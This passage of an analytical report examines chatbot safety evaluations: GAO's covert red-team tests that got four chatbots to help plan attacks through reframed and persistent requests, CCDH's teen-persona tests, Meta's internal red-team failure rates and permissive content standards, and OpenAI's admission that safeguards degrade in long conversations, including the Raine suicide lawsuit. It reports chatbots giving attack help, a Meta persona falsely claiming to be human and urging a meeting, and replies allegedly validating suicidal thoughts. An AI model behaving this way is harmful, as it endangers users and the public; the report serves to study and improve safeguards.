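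GAO withheld the prompts and describes the methods only as common ones. Reframing probably played a large part. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its reply to GAO, accepted that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The chatbot has little besides the user's words to judge intent from, and as Brinsa points out, this means the safeguard relies on a signal that the attacker writes. The earlier turns may also have helped.

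One company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, though GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. By then the investigators already had the information. A late suspension may still stop a real attacker from asking for more, at least until they open another account.

### What GAO counted as viable

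Cisco's biology test did not establish whether the chatbots' answers would have helped anyone. GAO's investigators tried to answer that question by consulting a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies, and by checking suggested materials and places in person. They didn't build anything, and they left some steps unverified for reasons of safety and time.

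GAO judged the plans "largely viable", meaning that a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided". It did not mean that the attack would succeed, which would also depend on things like the weather and the police. GAO reached this judgment even though the information contained mistakes, including a wrong date and inaccurate maps, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

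It's less clear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. GAO's summary describes the platforms as generating the plans, but MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled them from the platforms' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

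OpenAI's question is fair. A persona with little knowledge of AI changes what the chatbot is told about the user, but the person typing is still a professional investigator, who may notice a gap or an error that a novice would miss. The test is therefore good evidence that a capable person can get past the safeguards using an ordinary account, but weaker evidence that an ordinary person could do so as quickly or could turn the replies into a plan.

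### Three replies out of 325

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies and found that three, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO's investigators still got what they wanted from ChatGPT in their one test of it. Both results can be true because OpenAI counted individual replies, while GAO counted the result of the whole test.

An attacker keeps the useful replies, and the 322 acceptable ones don't make the other three any less useful. Refusals slow the attacker down, but they also lower the developer's failure rate. If the investigators had received another 100 refusals, the rate would have fallen to 0.7%, but they would have obtained the same information.

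Walsh recalled discussing more than 300 of GAO's prompts with one of the companies, almost certainly OpenAI, judging by the number. The company's representatives said that its chatbot had answered about a third of them harmlessly, refused a third, and redirected a third towards something less harmful. Excluding the refusals would raise the failure rate from 0.9% to about 1.4%, which is still low even though the safeguards failed in the test.

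Some of the harmless answers may also have been useful, since anyone planning a crime needs ordinary facts as well as forbidden ones. In its reply to GAO, OpenAI cited its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under it, a model should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate elsewhere. Whether an innocent-looking reply broke the rules therefore depends on what came before it. If OpenAI's reviewers read each reply in isolation, the count of three is probably too low. If they read the whole exchange, very few bad replies were enough.

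The chance of a failure also depends on the number of tries. If each of 325 replies had an independent 0.9% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one failure would be about 95%. To lower that to 10%, the failure rate would have to be about one reply in 3,000. GAO's tries weren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a company would need a rate far below 0.9% to withstand several hundred attempts by the same person.

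The two organisations also judged replies differently. OpenAI graded its own product against its own policy, while GAO assessed whether the information would help an attacker. A reply can help an attacker even if it complies with the policy, and can be useless to one even if it doesn't.

### What one test per platform can show

Anthropic objected that the tests were too few and didn't support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed, and also accepted that the results describe a single point in time. One success in one test is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 100%, so each platform's result shows only that failure was possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of finding an existence proof.

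If tests like these succeeded only half the time, the chance of four successes out of four would be about 6%. The four successes therefore suggest that the leading chatbots of that spring were generally weak against this kind of tester, although they can't show which was weakest.

Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had no baseline without AI and so couldn't measure uplift, the extra ability a user gains from the chatbot. GAO acknowledged that the details were not new and that many were already online. But it argued that the chatbots saved time, completing in hours what "could have taken weeks or months", and could suggest ideas that basic research wouldn't readily turn up. Testing those claims requires a comparison. Researchers could give similar people the same task, let half use a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, and have experts grade the results without knowing which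 group produced them. GAO replied that such a comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

The finding that the safeguards failed holds despite the missing baseline, because a chatbot that gives forbidden help has broken its rules even if the same facts are in a library. But the missing baseline weakens any estimate of how much more dangerous the chatbots make an attacker, including "hours instead of months", which GAO judged rather than measured.

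SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it varies its moderation by type of account and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. If lower risk means lighter moderation, anyone can get it by buying a subscription, as the investigators did.

### OpenAI's rerun on a newer model

All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it had improved its training and moderation, including refusals of requests that hide a criminal purpose. OpenAI reran GAO's requests on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. According to FedScoop, OpenAI said the new model refused the requests behind the three bad replies. IBTimes UK reports that the rerun covered the requests behind all 325 replies and generally produced more refusals and safer alternatives.

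This shows that OpenAI had fixed, or at least reduced, the particular failures that GAO found, but not that GAO would fail against GPT-6 Astra. GAO's prewritten prompts had failed against the older model too, and the investigators succeeded by changing their approach after each refusal. When GPT-6 Astra refuses a message that its predecessor answered, a replay just sends the next message on the list, whereas an investigator would have written a new one.

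Replaying a conversation like GAO's is also difficult because each follow-up responded to something ChatGPT had just written. If OpenAI kept the old replies, GPT-6 Astra was given a conversation containing answers it might never have produced. If the new model wrote its own replies, many of GAO's later messages would no longer have made sense. Either way, the rerun is closer to a test with fixed prompts than to what GAO did.

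OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists static tests of attempts to get round refusals and multi-turn tests under separate headings. A new covert test of GPT-6 Astra, with fresh investigators and the same time limit, would be much more informative than a replay.

The next model may also lose the improvement, because resistance to jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals) can fall from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6 Astra's successors for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI caught that decline before release.

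### Getting the findings to the developers

Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings. In an October letter, it asked for any further detail GAO could share so it could "reproduce the results and potentially use them to strengthen our safeguards", according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI must have had the conversations, since it counted and graded the replies, but Anthropic apparently didn't have enough detail to do the same.

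GAO had good reason to withhold its prompts from the public, because people could have used them to repeat the attacks. That reason applies much less to the developer that has to fix the problem. To reproduce a failure, the developer needs the messages in order, the replies, the date, the model version and the type of account. It also helps to know whether a refusal came from the model or a filter, and how often the same approach worked. A confidential report to the developer has to include these details, even if a public summary omits them.

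In software security, the long-established custom is that the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the manufacturer and allows time for repairs before publishing. With chatbots, a manufacturer could train its model to refuse the exact messages it received and leave the underlying weakness alone. An outside tester can guard against this by sharing most of the successful conversations and holding back a few for a later retest. Prompt reporting also matters. About half a year after the testing, Anthropic was still asking for details, and the companies had already changed their products.

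Confidential cooperation can also reduce a tester's independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators working inside the companies could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it has previously worked with decide what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text of reports.

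GAO avoided such negotiations by testing covertly with ordinary accounts, so the companies couldn't prepare for the test or veto the conclusions. But GAO also had no access to their internal records, so it couldn't tell whether the deleted chat history was a safeguard or an error, which an evaluator inside the company could have checked.

### The CCDH and CNN test of ten chatbots

Eight months before GAO's report, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, and CNN published a simpler test called *Killer Apps*. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help planning violent attacks. They tested the default free versions between 5 November and 11 December 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), and collected 720 replies.

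GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. The researchers didn't need elaborate methods to get around the refusals. Claude, however, mostly refused.

Because CCDH counted replies, it could report how often each chatbot helped, which GAO couldn't. If CCDH divided the replies equally among the chatbots, each gave 72, and its rate has a margin of error of up to about 12 percentage points. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish a chatbot that nearly always helps from one that usually refuses, but too small to rank chatbots with similar rates. It also doesn't show what a more persistent user would have got from the chatbots that refused.

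The two tests seem at first to conflict, because GAO's opening prompts failed on all four of its platforms, while CCDH found most chatbots helpful from the start. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were in both tests. Only two of CCDH's ten chatbots, one of them Claude, helped in half of their responses or fewer, so ChatGPT, Gemini or both must have helped in more than half.

Both sets of results can be right. CCDH could count a reply that gave one piece of practical help, while GAO was looking for information that would support a whole plan. A chatbot could well answer simple questions about an attack but refuse to provide the whole plan. GAO also took its opening prompts from published sources, which developers may already have trained their chatbots to refuse, and it ran its tests some months later, possibly on better-protected versions.

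The two measures can give very different results for the same chatbot. Claude mostly refused CCDH's researchers, but GAO's investigators, who had up to 24 working hours and could keep rewording their requests, got what they wanted from it in less than 12.

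## Meta's internal red-team report of June 2025

Unlike GAO and CCDH, which published their results, companies usually test their own products in private, and outsiders seldom see a failure rate that the company didn't choose to release. An exception came in February 2026, when a New Mexico jury saw an internal Meta report during the state's lawsuit against the company over the safety of children on its platforms.

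The report, dated 6 June 2025, gives the results of red teaming a chatbot product. The product failed in 66.8% of tests concerning child sexual exploitation, 63.6% of those concerning sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% of those concerning suicide and self-harm, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). Axios took the figures from a video of the trial. Courtroom View Network, which published the video, notes in *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) that it covers only proceedings held in front of the jury, so the jurors evidently saw the document.

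Damon McCoy, a computer science professor at New York University, explained the results in court. *Expert stresses Meta products' addictive nature in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the state had hired him as an expert witness. McCoy said the document gave the product's results "when it was deployed". Meta says that it never launched the product because of these results, and that red teaming doesn't show what users experience. The two accounts conflict over whether Meta stopped a dangerous product before release or deployed one that children may have been using.

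### What the three percentages leave out

The public record includes the report's date, categories and rates, but not the number of attempts, the length of the conversations, who or what judged the results, the product's name or who received the report.

Arithmetic narrows the first gap a little, because only certain fractions round to a given percentage. If each rate is failures divided by attempts, 66.8% requires at least 184 attempts (with 123 failures). The other two rates could come from much smaller samples.

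| Category | Failure rate | Fewest attempts that could give this rate | Margin of error at that number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% | 184 | 7 points |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% | 11 | 28 points |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% | 31 | 18 points |

Meta probably made far more than 11 attempts in the second category, but nobody outside the company can be sure. The rate for child sexual exploitation is unlikely to be a chance result of a tiny sample, though the order of the three categories might be.

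Whether Meta counted replies or conversations matters more. If the 66.8% refers to single replies, the product broke the rules in about two of every three replies. If it refers to conversations with ten independent tries in each, a failure rate of about 10% per try would produce it. Two-thirds would be a very bad failure rate for a single-turn test but, by Cisco's figures, a fairly ordinary one for a multi-turn test of an open-weight model.

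An unreliable judge is less of a worry here than it was for assistants that rarely fail, because only a very bad judge could make a safe product appear to fail this often. If a judge caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless replies, a measured violation rate of 66.8% would mean a true rate of about 73%. If it wrongly flagged 30% of harmless replies while still catching 90% of violations, the true rate would be about 61%.

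The choice of prompts could explain more, because red teams often reuse prompts that worked on earlier models, and a test made up of these is almost certain to produce a high failure rate. The product may also have lacked some of the filters and instructions that Meta planned to add before launch. Without knowing which safeguards were switched on, one can't tell whether Meta tested a nearly finished product or an early version not meant for release.

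The category names are also vague. "Child sexual exploitation" could cover both a chatbot that engages in sexual role-play with a user who claims to be 14 and one that helps an adult approach children. A company would need different safeguards for each, because the child at risk is the user in the first case and someone the user might harm in the second. The report's second category is even vaguer, since it combines sexual crimes, violence and hate into one figure. A product could do well on one of these and very badly on another.

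Without a list of recipients, the report can't show what Meta's executives knew in June 2025. It might have gone to the chief executive or only to a dozen engineers.

### Was the product ever released?

Teenagers could already use Meta's chatbots when the report was written. In July 2024, Meta had released AI Studio, a tool that lets people create their own chatbot characters. Meta suspended teenagers' access to AI characters in all its apps worldwide in January 2026, according to Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026). Meta said it was developing an updated version for teenagers. Expansión notes that the suspension coincided with the start of the New Mexico trial.

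If the red team had tested AI Studio or the existing characters, McCoy would be right that the product was deployed, because AI Studio had been public for more than ten months. Meta would also have left the characters open to teenagers for about seven months after seeing the results, and its statement that it didn't launch the product would be false.

The dates fit Meta's account just as well if the red team had tested something new, such as a new kind of character or a version built on a different model. Companies routinely test a new version while the old one is in use. The dates do rule out the January 2026 suspension as the decision Meta is referring to, because teenagers were already using the product by then, and Meta describes a decision not to launch one.

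*Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that McCoy also testified that internal documents showed Meta had released its chatbot features and its Reels video feature without proper testing. A red-team report written nearly a year after AI Studio came out would fit that testimony, if AI Studio was what the team tested. But the testimony is also compatible with Meta's account, because Meta could have released its first chatbots with too little testing, then tested a later one properly and held it back.

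Meta knows whether it launched the product but has an interest in the answer. McCoy had access to the document but was working for the other side, and may have used "deployed" loosely. Engineers also use the word for putting software on a test server that customers can't reach. The revised Axios headline calls the product "unreleased", which matches Meta's account. The simplest explanation that fits both accounts is that Meta tested an unreleased addition to a family of chatbots that was already public, but this is a guess. Meta could settle the matter by naming the product and publishing the record of its decision.

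Such a record would also show whether the test results led to the decision. Companies sometimes drop products because of cost or lack of interest, and so far the public has only Meta's word that safety was the reason here. If Meta's account is accurate, red teaming worked as intended. A team that finds serious failures before launch should produce alarming numbers, and a company that expects to be punished for them may test less or record less.

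If the cancelled product used the same model or filters as Meta's already released chatbot characters that teenagers could talk to, its test results were a warning about those characters too. The obvious next step would have been to run the same tests on them, but the public record doesn't show whether Meta did.

By then, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's live chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries a Reuters story from August 2025. The argument over the launch therefore has little bearing on whether Meta's public chatbots ever failed in this way, and much more on how much Meta knew and when.

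### Why a red-team failure rate isn't a user failure rate

Meta's other argument, that red teaming doesn't show what users experience, is correct within limits. Some descriptions of the report have blurred the difference between red-team results and ordinary use. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, an announcement from McCoy's own university, describes Meta's chatbots as violating content policies "up to 67% of the time". That figure is the share of deliberate attempts to make a product violate the policies that succeeded, but a reader could easily take it as the share of all conversations with a Meta chatbot that violate them.

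To get from one rate to the other, one needs to know how often users do what the testers did. Let *q* be the share of real conversations that resemble the test, and *f* the share of those in which the chatbot fails. If it never fails in any other conversation, the failure rate among all conversations is

*q* × *f*

If *f* is 66.8% and one conversation in a thousand resembles the test, the overall rate is 0.067%, or about one conversation in 1,500. If one in ten resembles the test, the rate is 6.7%. The red team measured only something like *f*, and a company has to study real conversations to estimate *q*.

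Even *f* may be different for ordinary users. Testers know which approaches tend to work, and they keep going after a refusal. A teenager who asks a blunt question and gives up when the chatbot refuses will see fewer failures. The mix of subjects also differs. If the red team spent a third of its effort on self-harm, that doesn't mean a third of teenagers' risky conversations are about self-harm.

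The actual rate of harm could be higher than the red-team rate, because a chatbot built for companionship can start a harmful conversation that the user never asked for. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) describes a Meta character called "Big Sis Billie" that opened a romantic conversation with a man who had cognitive difficulties, insisted that it was a real person and proposed a meeting. He died after a fall on his way there. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji work for EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stricter rules, but the example shows that a test that only counts how often a chatbot gives in to requests for forbidden content would miss an important danger.

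Small rates can also affect many people. New Mexico has a fairly small population, but Instagram had 195,453 monthly users aged 13 to 17 there in March 2024, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). If one in a thousand of them had a conversation like the red team's each month, and the chatbot failed in 66.8% of these, about 130 teenagers a month, or 0.067% of the state's teenage users, would receive a reply that Meta's rules forbid.

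Teenagers are also more likely than most users to try to get around a chatbot's rules, as a red team does. Meta itself presented evidence at the trial that adolescents often work around its age checks and other safety tools. Judge Bryan Biedscheid contrasted this with what he called Meta's "exasperated surprise" that adolescents and others weren't using its chatbots as instructed. He concluded that a company should expect users to misuse chatbots, maliciously or out of mischief, in ways that harm themselves or others. Attempts to get around the rules are part of normal use for a product open to minors, so a company can't dismiss its red-team results as something that happens only in a laboratory.

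At a failure rate this high, a young person also wouldn't need much skill or patience to get past the chatbot's refusals. If each attempt independently had a 66.8% chance of success, two attempts, which many teenagers would make, would succeed at least once 89% of the time. This assumes that the rate is per attempt and that a teenager's attempts are as good as a tester's, neither of which is certain. Even so, success wouldn't take the unusual determination it would at a 1% failure rate.

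### What Meta's rules allowed

A failure rate also depends on the rules the judge applies. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards.

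Global News reports that the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He also admitted the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

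The passages were still in the standards when the red team wrote its report in June 2025, because Meta apparently removed them only that August. If the judge worked from the standards, a romantic conversation with a child could have counted as a pass. The 66.8% would then include only replies that broke these permissive rules, and a stricter judge would have found more violations. This problem wouldn't arise if the judge worked from the policies that Stone described. The public record doesn't show which rules the judge used.

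The same doubt applies to hate speech, which the standards banned except for statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. In one example, it was acceptable to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A judge following that exception would have passed replies that most people would call hateful.

Permissive rules are a different problem from failed refusals. A chatbot that always follows a rule that permits harmful replies has an attack success rate of zero. More refusal training won't help, because it teaches the model to follow the rule, so someone has to change the rule itself. Red teams can help by reporting replies that seem harmful even though the rules permit them, but only if the company lets testers question the rules as well as apply them.

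After the Reuters story, Senator Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records on the subject and hand over documents so that Congress could investigate (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). Senator Markey again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether. He noted that Meta had called the passages an error but found it inexplicable that they had got into the document. Several departments had approved them, which makes the error harder to understand than if one careless writer had made it.

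Filings unsealed in the New Mexico case include warnings from Meta employees about AI companions, chatbots meant for personal and sometimes romantic conversation. Press reports had described similar objections before the trial. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, summarising those reports, write that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, largely ignored staff who opposed giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic and sexual role-play. They add that employees believed he didn't want Meta to miss out on a potentially lucrative use of its chatbots.

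That is a secondhand summary by critics of the company, and a warning about a planned product isn't a test result. Still, staff objections can show that somebody recognised the danger and raised it with people who could act, which a failure rate can't show. The June 2025 report gives detailed figures, but there is no public list of who read it. Testimony about who received it and what they did next would link those figures to what people at the company knew and did.

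### Meta's tests of rival chatbots

Meta also tested other companies' chatbots, on a much larger scale than is known for the June report. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, which summarises a WIRED investigation, describes a Meta project called "Cannes" that its contractor Covalen ran. Hundreds of workers created accounts with birthdates that made the users under 18, sent the chatbots prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. Many of the prompts were written as if by children in crisis. One round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts, and the project continued until at least April 2026.

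If Covalen divided the 45,000 prompts equally among the three chatbots, the margin of sampling error for each would be less than one percentage point. The workers also used accounts registered to minors, and a chatbot may apply stricter rules to such accounts. It isn't clear whether the June red team used them too.

The results would help in interpreting the June figures. If rival products failed 60% of the time on the same prompts, the prompts were probably very hard, but if they failed only 5% of the time, Meta's product was unusually weak at 66.8%. No failure rates for the rivals are public, though, and the documents WIRED reviewed don't show what Meta did with the rivals' replies. Meta said it hadn't used the replies to train its own models.

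Meta called the project responsible, industry-standard safety testing. Character.AI said the testing violated its terms of service, and OpenAI said it was looking into the matter. Google hadn't approved the tests and couldn't tell from the available information whether they broke its terms. GAO also tested covertly but then showed the companies its findings. The companies Meta tested didn't know about the project, so if the workers found a chatbot giving dangerous replies to children, its developer didn't hear about it.

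### The verdict and the order on chatbots

New Mexico won its case, but the verdict covered much more than chatbots. The state had sued in December 2023, before AI Studio existed. TechCentral reports that the state's investigation began with accounts on Facebook and Instagram that posed as children under 14 and received sexual material and approaches from adults. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the state's lawyers challenged how Meta had designed and maintained its products and accused it of deceiving the public, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice.

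Meta told the jury in its opening statement that it had deceived nobody. Its lawyer said the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Such a general warning would be a weak defense if Meta knew that a product teenagers were using failed in two-thirds of tests, but a much stronger one if the product had never reached them. The disagreement over the launch therefore matters to the deception claim as well.

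On 24 March 2026, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion. The jury was instructed to base the number of violations on people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of its risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. The 75,000 therefore isn't a count of chatbot failures, and the verdict doesn't show how much weight, if any, the jurors gave the red-team report.

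In a second phase, without a jury, Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the general public. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treating young people, and to change how Facebook and Instagram work in the state. With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal (Hay, Knauth and Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026).

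Biedscheid doesn't mention the June 2025 report in his decision. On the dangers of chatbots, he cited second-phase testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots to create sexualised interactions. Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with minors. To meet the first requirement, Meta has to know which users are under 18, and Biedscheid acknowledged that age is hard to establish for the youngest users.

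Biedscheid ordered Meta to "prevent" certain conversations but did not say what failure rate would count as compliance. Taken literally, the order allows no failures, and no chatbot that researchers have tested thoroughly meets that standard. For new child sexual abuse material, by contrast, he ordered Meta to improve its detection rate by at least 5% by the end of the five-year period. Meta must report every six months on its compliance with each measure, although an appeal pauses the five-year period if Meta posts a bond. Biedscheid refused the state's request for a child safety monitor and did not require Meta to red team its chatbots.

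## ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI itself disclosed a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards, whereas Meta's test results became public through a trial. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on its website on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company over his death. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many messages over a long period.

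OpenAI's statement is better evidence that safeguards really weaken than anything in Cisco's tests, because OpenAI can study both the model and a huge number of real conversations. But OpenAI didn't say how often the safeguards fail, how long a conversation has to be, which models have the problem, or when it found out. It also didn't describe a test, so readers can't tell whether the earlier messages cause the failure or a long conversation just gives ChatGPT more opportunities to fail.

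OpenAI also admitted that, regardless of a conversation's length, its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. The company was also looking for ways to make ChatGPT respond properly when a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. The problem in that case may be that the new chat lacks information from the earlier one, rather than that a safeguard has weakened.

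A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Cisco later found that turning reasoning on halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, which suggests that OpenAI's decision was sensible.

### A distressed user isn't an attacker

GAO's investigators wanted forbidden information and tried to get around every refusal. Someone in distress may have a long conversation only because they want to talk. They may also reword a question after a refusal, perhaps because they are ashamed or undecided, and ChatGPT can't easily distinguish this from an attack.

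A heavy user can therefore run into a rare failure without trying. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son Adam, the boy who died, sent ChatGPT more than 300 messages in a single day in his final weeks. If one reply in a thousand broke the rules, independently of the others, there would be a 26% chance of at least one such reply in 300 messages. That estimate is too high for a typical user, since most messages don't touch on anything dangerous, but a failure rate that looks negligible on a benchmark can matter a lot for someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day.

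A bare refusal passes a test about weapons, but it may be a failure when someone has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, because it leaves out the hotline number or the advice to tell somebody. An attack success rate counts only forbidden content, so it misses these omissions.

Suspending a would-be bomber's account makes sense, but suspending a suicidal teenager's could leave them with nobody to talk to. OpenAI's rules told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised a mental health problem. The Raines say a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by immediately stating that it isn't human and directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. Staying in the conversation gives ChatGPT more chances to persuade the user to get help, but also more chances to do harm. If OpenAI is right that its safeguards weaken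 as conversations get longer, that is an argument for handing the user over to a person early.

### What the Raines allege about GPT-4o's testing

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died on 11 April 2025. His parents allege that over thousands of chats, ChatGPT's GPT-4o model validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The many replies they quote are evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but a court has yet to decide whether they represent the conversations fairly or whether ChatGPT caused his death.

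The Raines infer their claim about testing from the system card for a later model, GPT-5, which OpenAI published 15 months after it released GPT-4o. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death*, the card shows that GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. The Raines conclude that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", even though it had designed the model for long conversations.

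OpenAI's *GPT-5* card doesn't establish that, though it may well be true. The card describes the multi-turn set as new, so OpenAI can't have used that set before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024, but it could have used others. The company's test records from that spring would settle the matter, and the Raines can ask for them in the litigation.

As with Cisco's figures, the 26.5-point gap between GPT-4o's two scores mixes the effect of longer conversations with the effect of harder material, so it doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length. OpenAI replaced its older test set because models were scoring close to the maximum, and it built the new one around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. If GPT-4o was one of those models, the new set includes some of its own failures, and the model was bound to score badly. The online version of the next card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1*,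 includes a warning that error rates on this set don't represent average traffic.

PPC Land also describes the scores as success rates for "identifying" self-harm content, which isn't quite right. The metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids. A model that wrote nothing forbidden could get a perfect score without recognising that a user was in danger.

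Later suits put more emphasis on rushed testing. In two June 2026 complaints, Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week. The wording is nearly identical, so they amount to a single allegation. A rushed test can still include multi-turn conversations, although long ones take longer to run and grade.

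### Did the safeguards fail, or did the rules change?

The Raines also blame OpenAI's written rules, which they can quote. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, in which it told the model to stay in the conversation with users who have mental health problems, give them space to feel heard and encourage them to seek support. In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care in risky situations, though the model still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

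The Raines say the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The passage they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a user who writes that life feels meaningless. OpenAI also gives a different timeline. It says it has trained its models since early 2023, more than a year before the Model Spec, to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy.

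If ChatGPT kept talking because it was following its rules, then staying in the conversation was the intended behaviour, and more training to follow the rules wouldn't have changed it. But no version of the rules that the Raines quote allowed ChatGPT to help someone plan a suicide. Any reply that did so broke the rules, however long the conversation had been.

A filter may have failed too. On the day he died, Adam uploaded an image that OpenAI's moderation tool scored at 0% for self-harm risk, despite months of warning signs in his earlier chats, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. This seems more like the fault OpenAI admitted in its filters than a weakening of the model's training over a long conversation, because a tool that scores each item separately would make the same mistake in a new conversation.

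OpenAI's August statement described short exchanges with ChatGPT as common. The Raines read too much into it when they write that the company acknowledged that long, multi-turn conversations are how people actually use ChatGPT. Both descriptions could be true of different people, since a small group of heavy users can have very long conversations while most users ask a question and leave.

### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

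OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The 100 referrals don't contradict the Raines' account, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and do harm in another. OpenAI made a similar argument to GAO when it found only three bad replies among 325. The timing of the referrals would be more informative than their number. If ChatGPT recommended help in most of Adam's risky conversations in the autumn but in few of them by April, that would be direct evidence that its safeguards weakened over time, while a steady share would be evidence against weakening. The chat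 history could show which happened, though the February change to the Model Spec would complicate the comparison.

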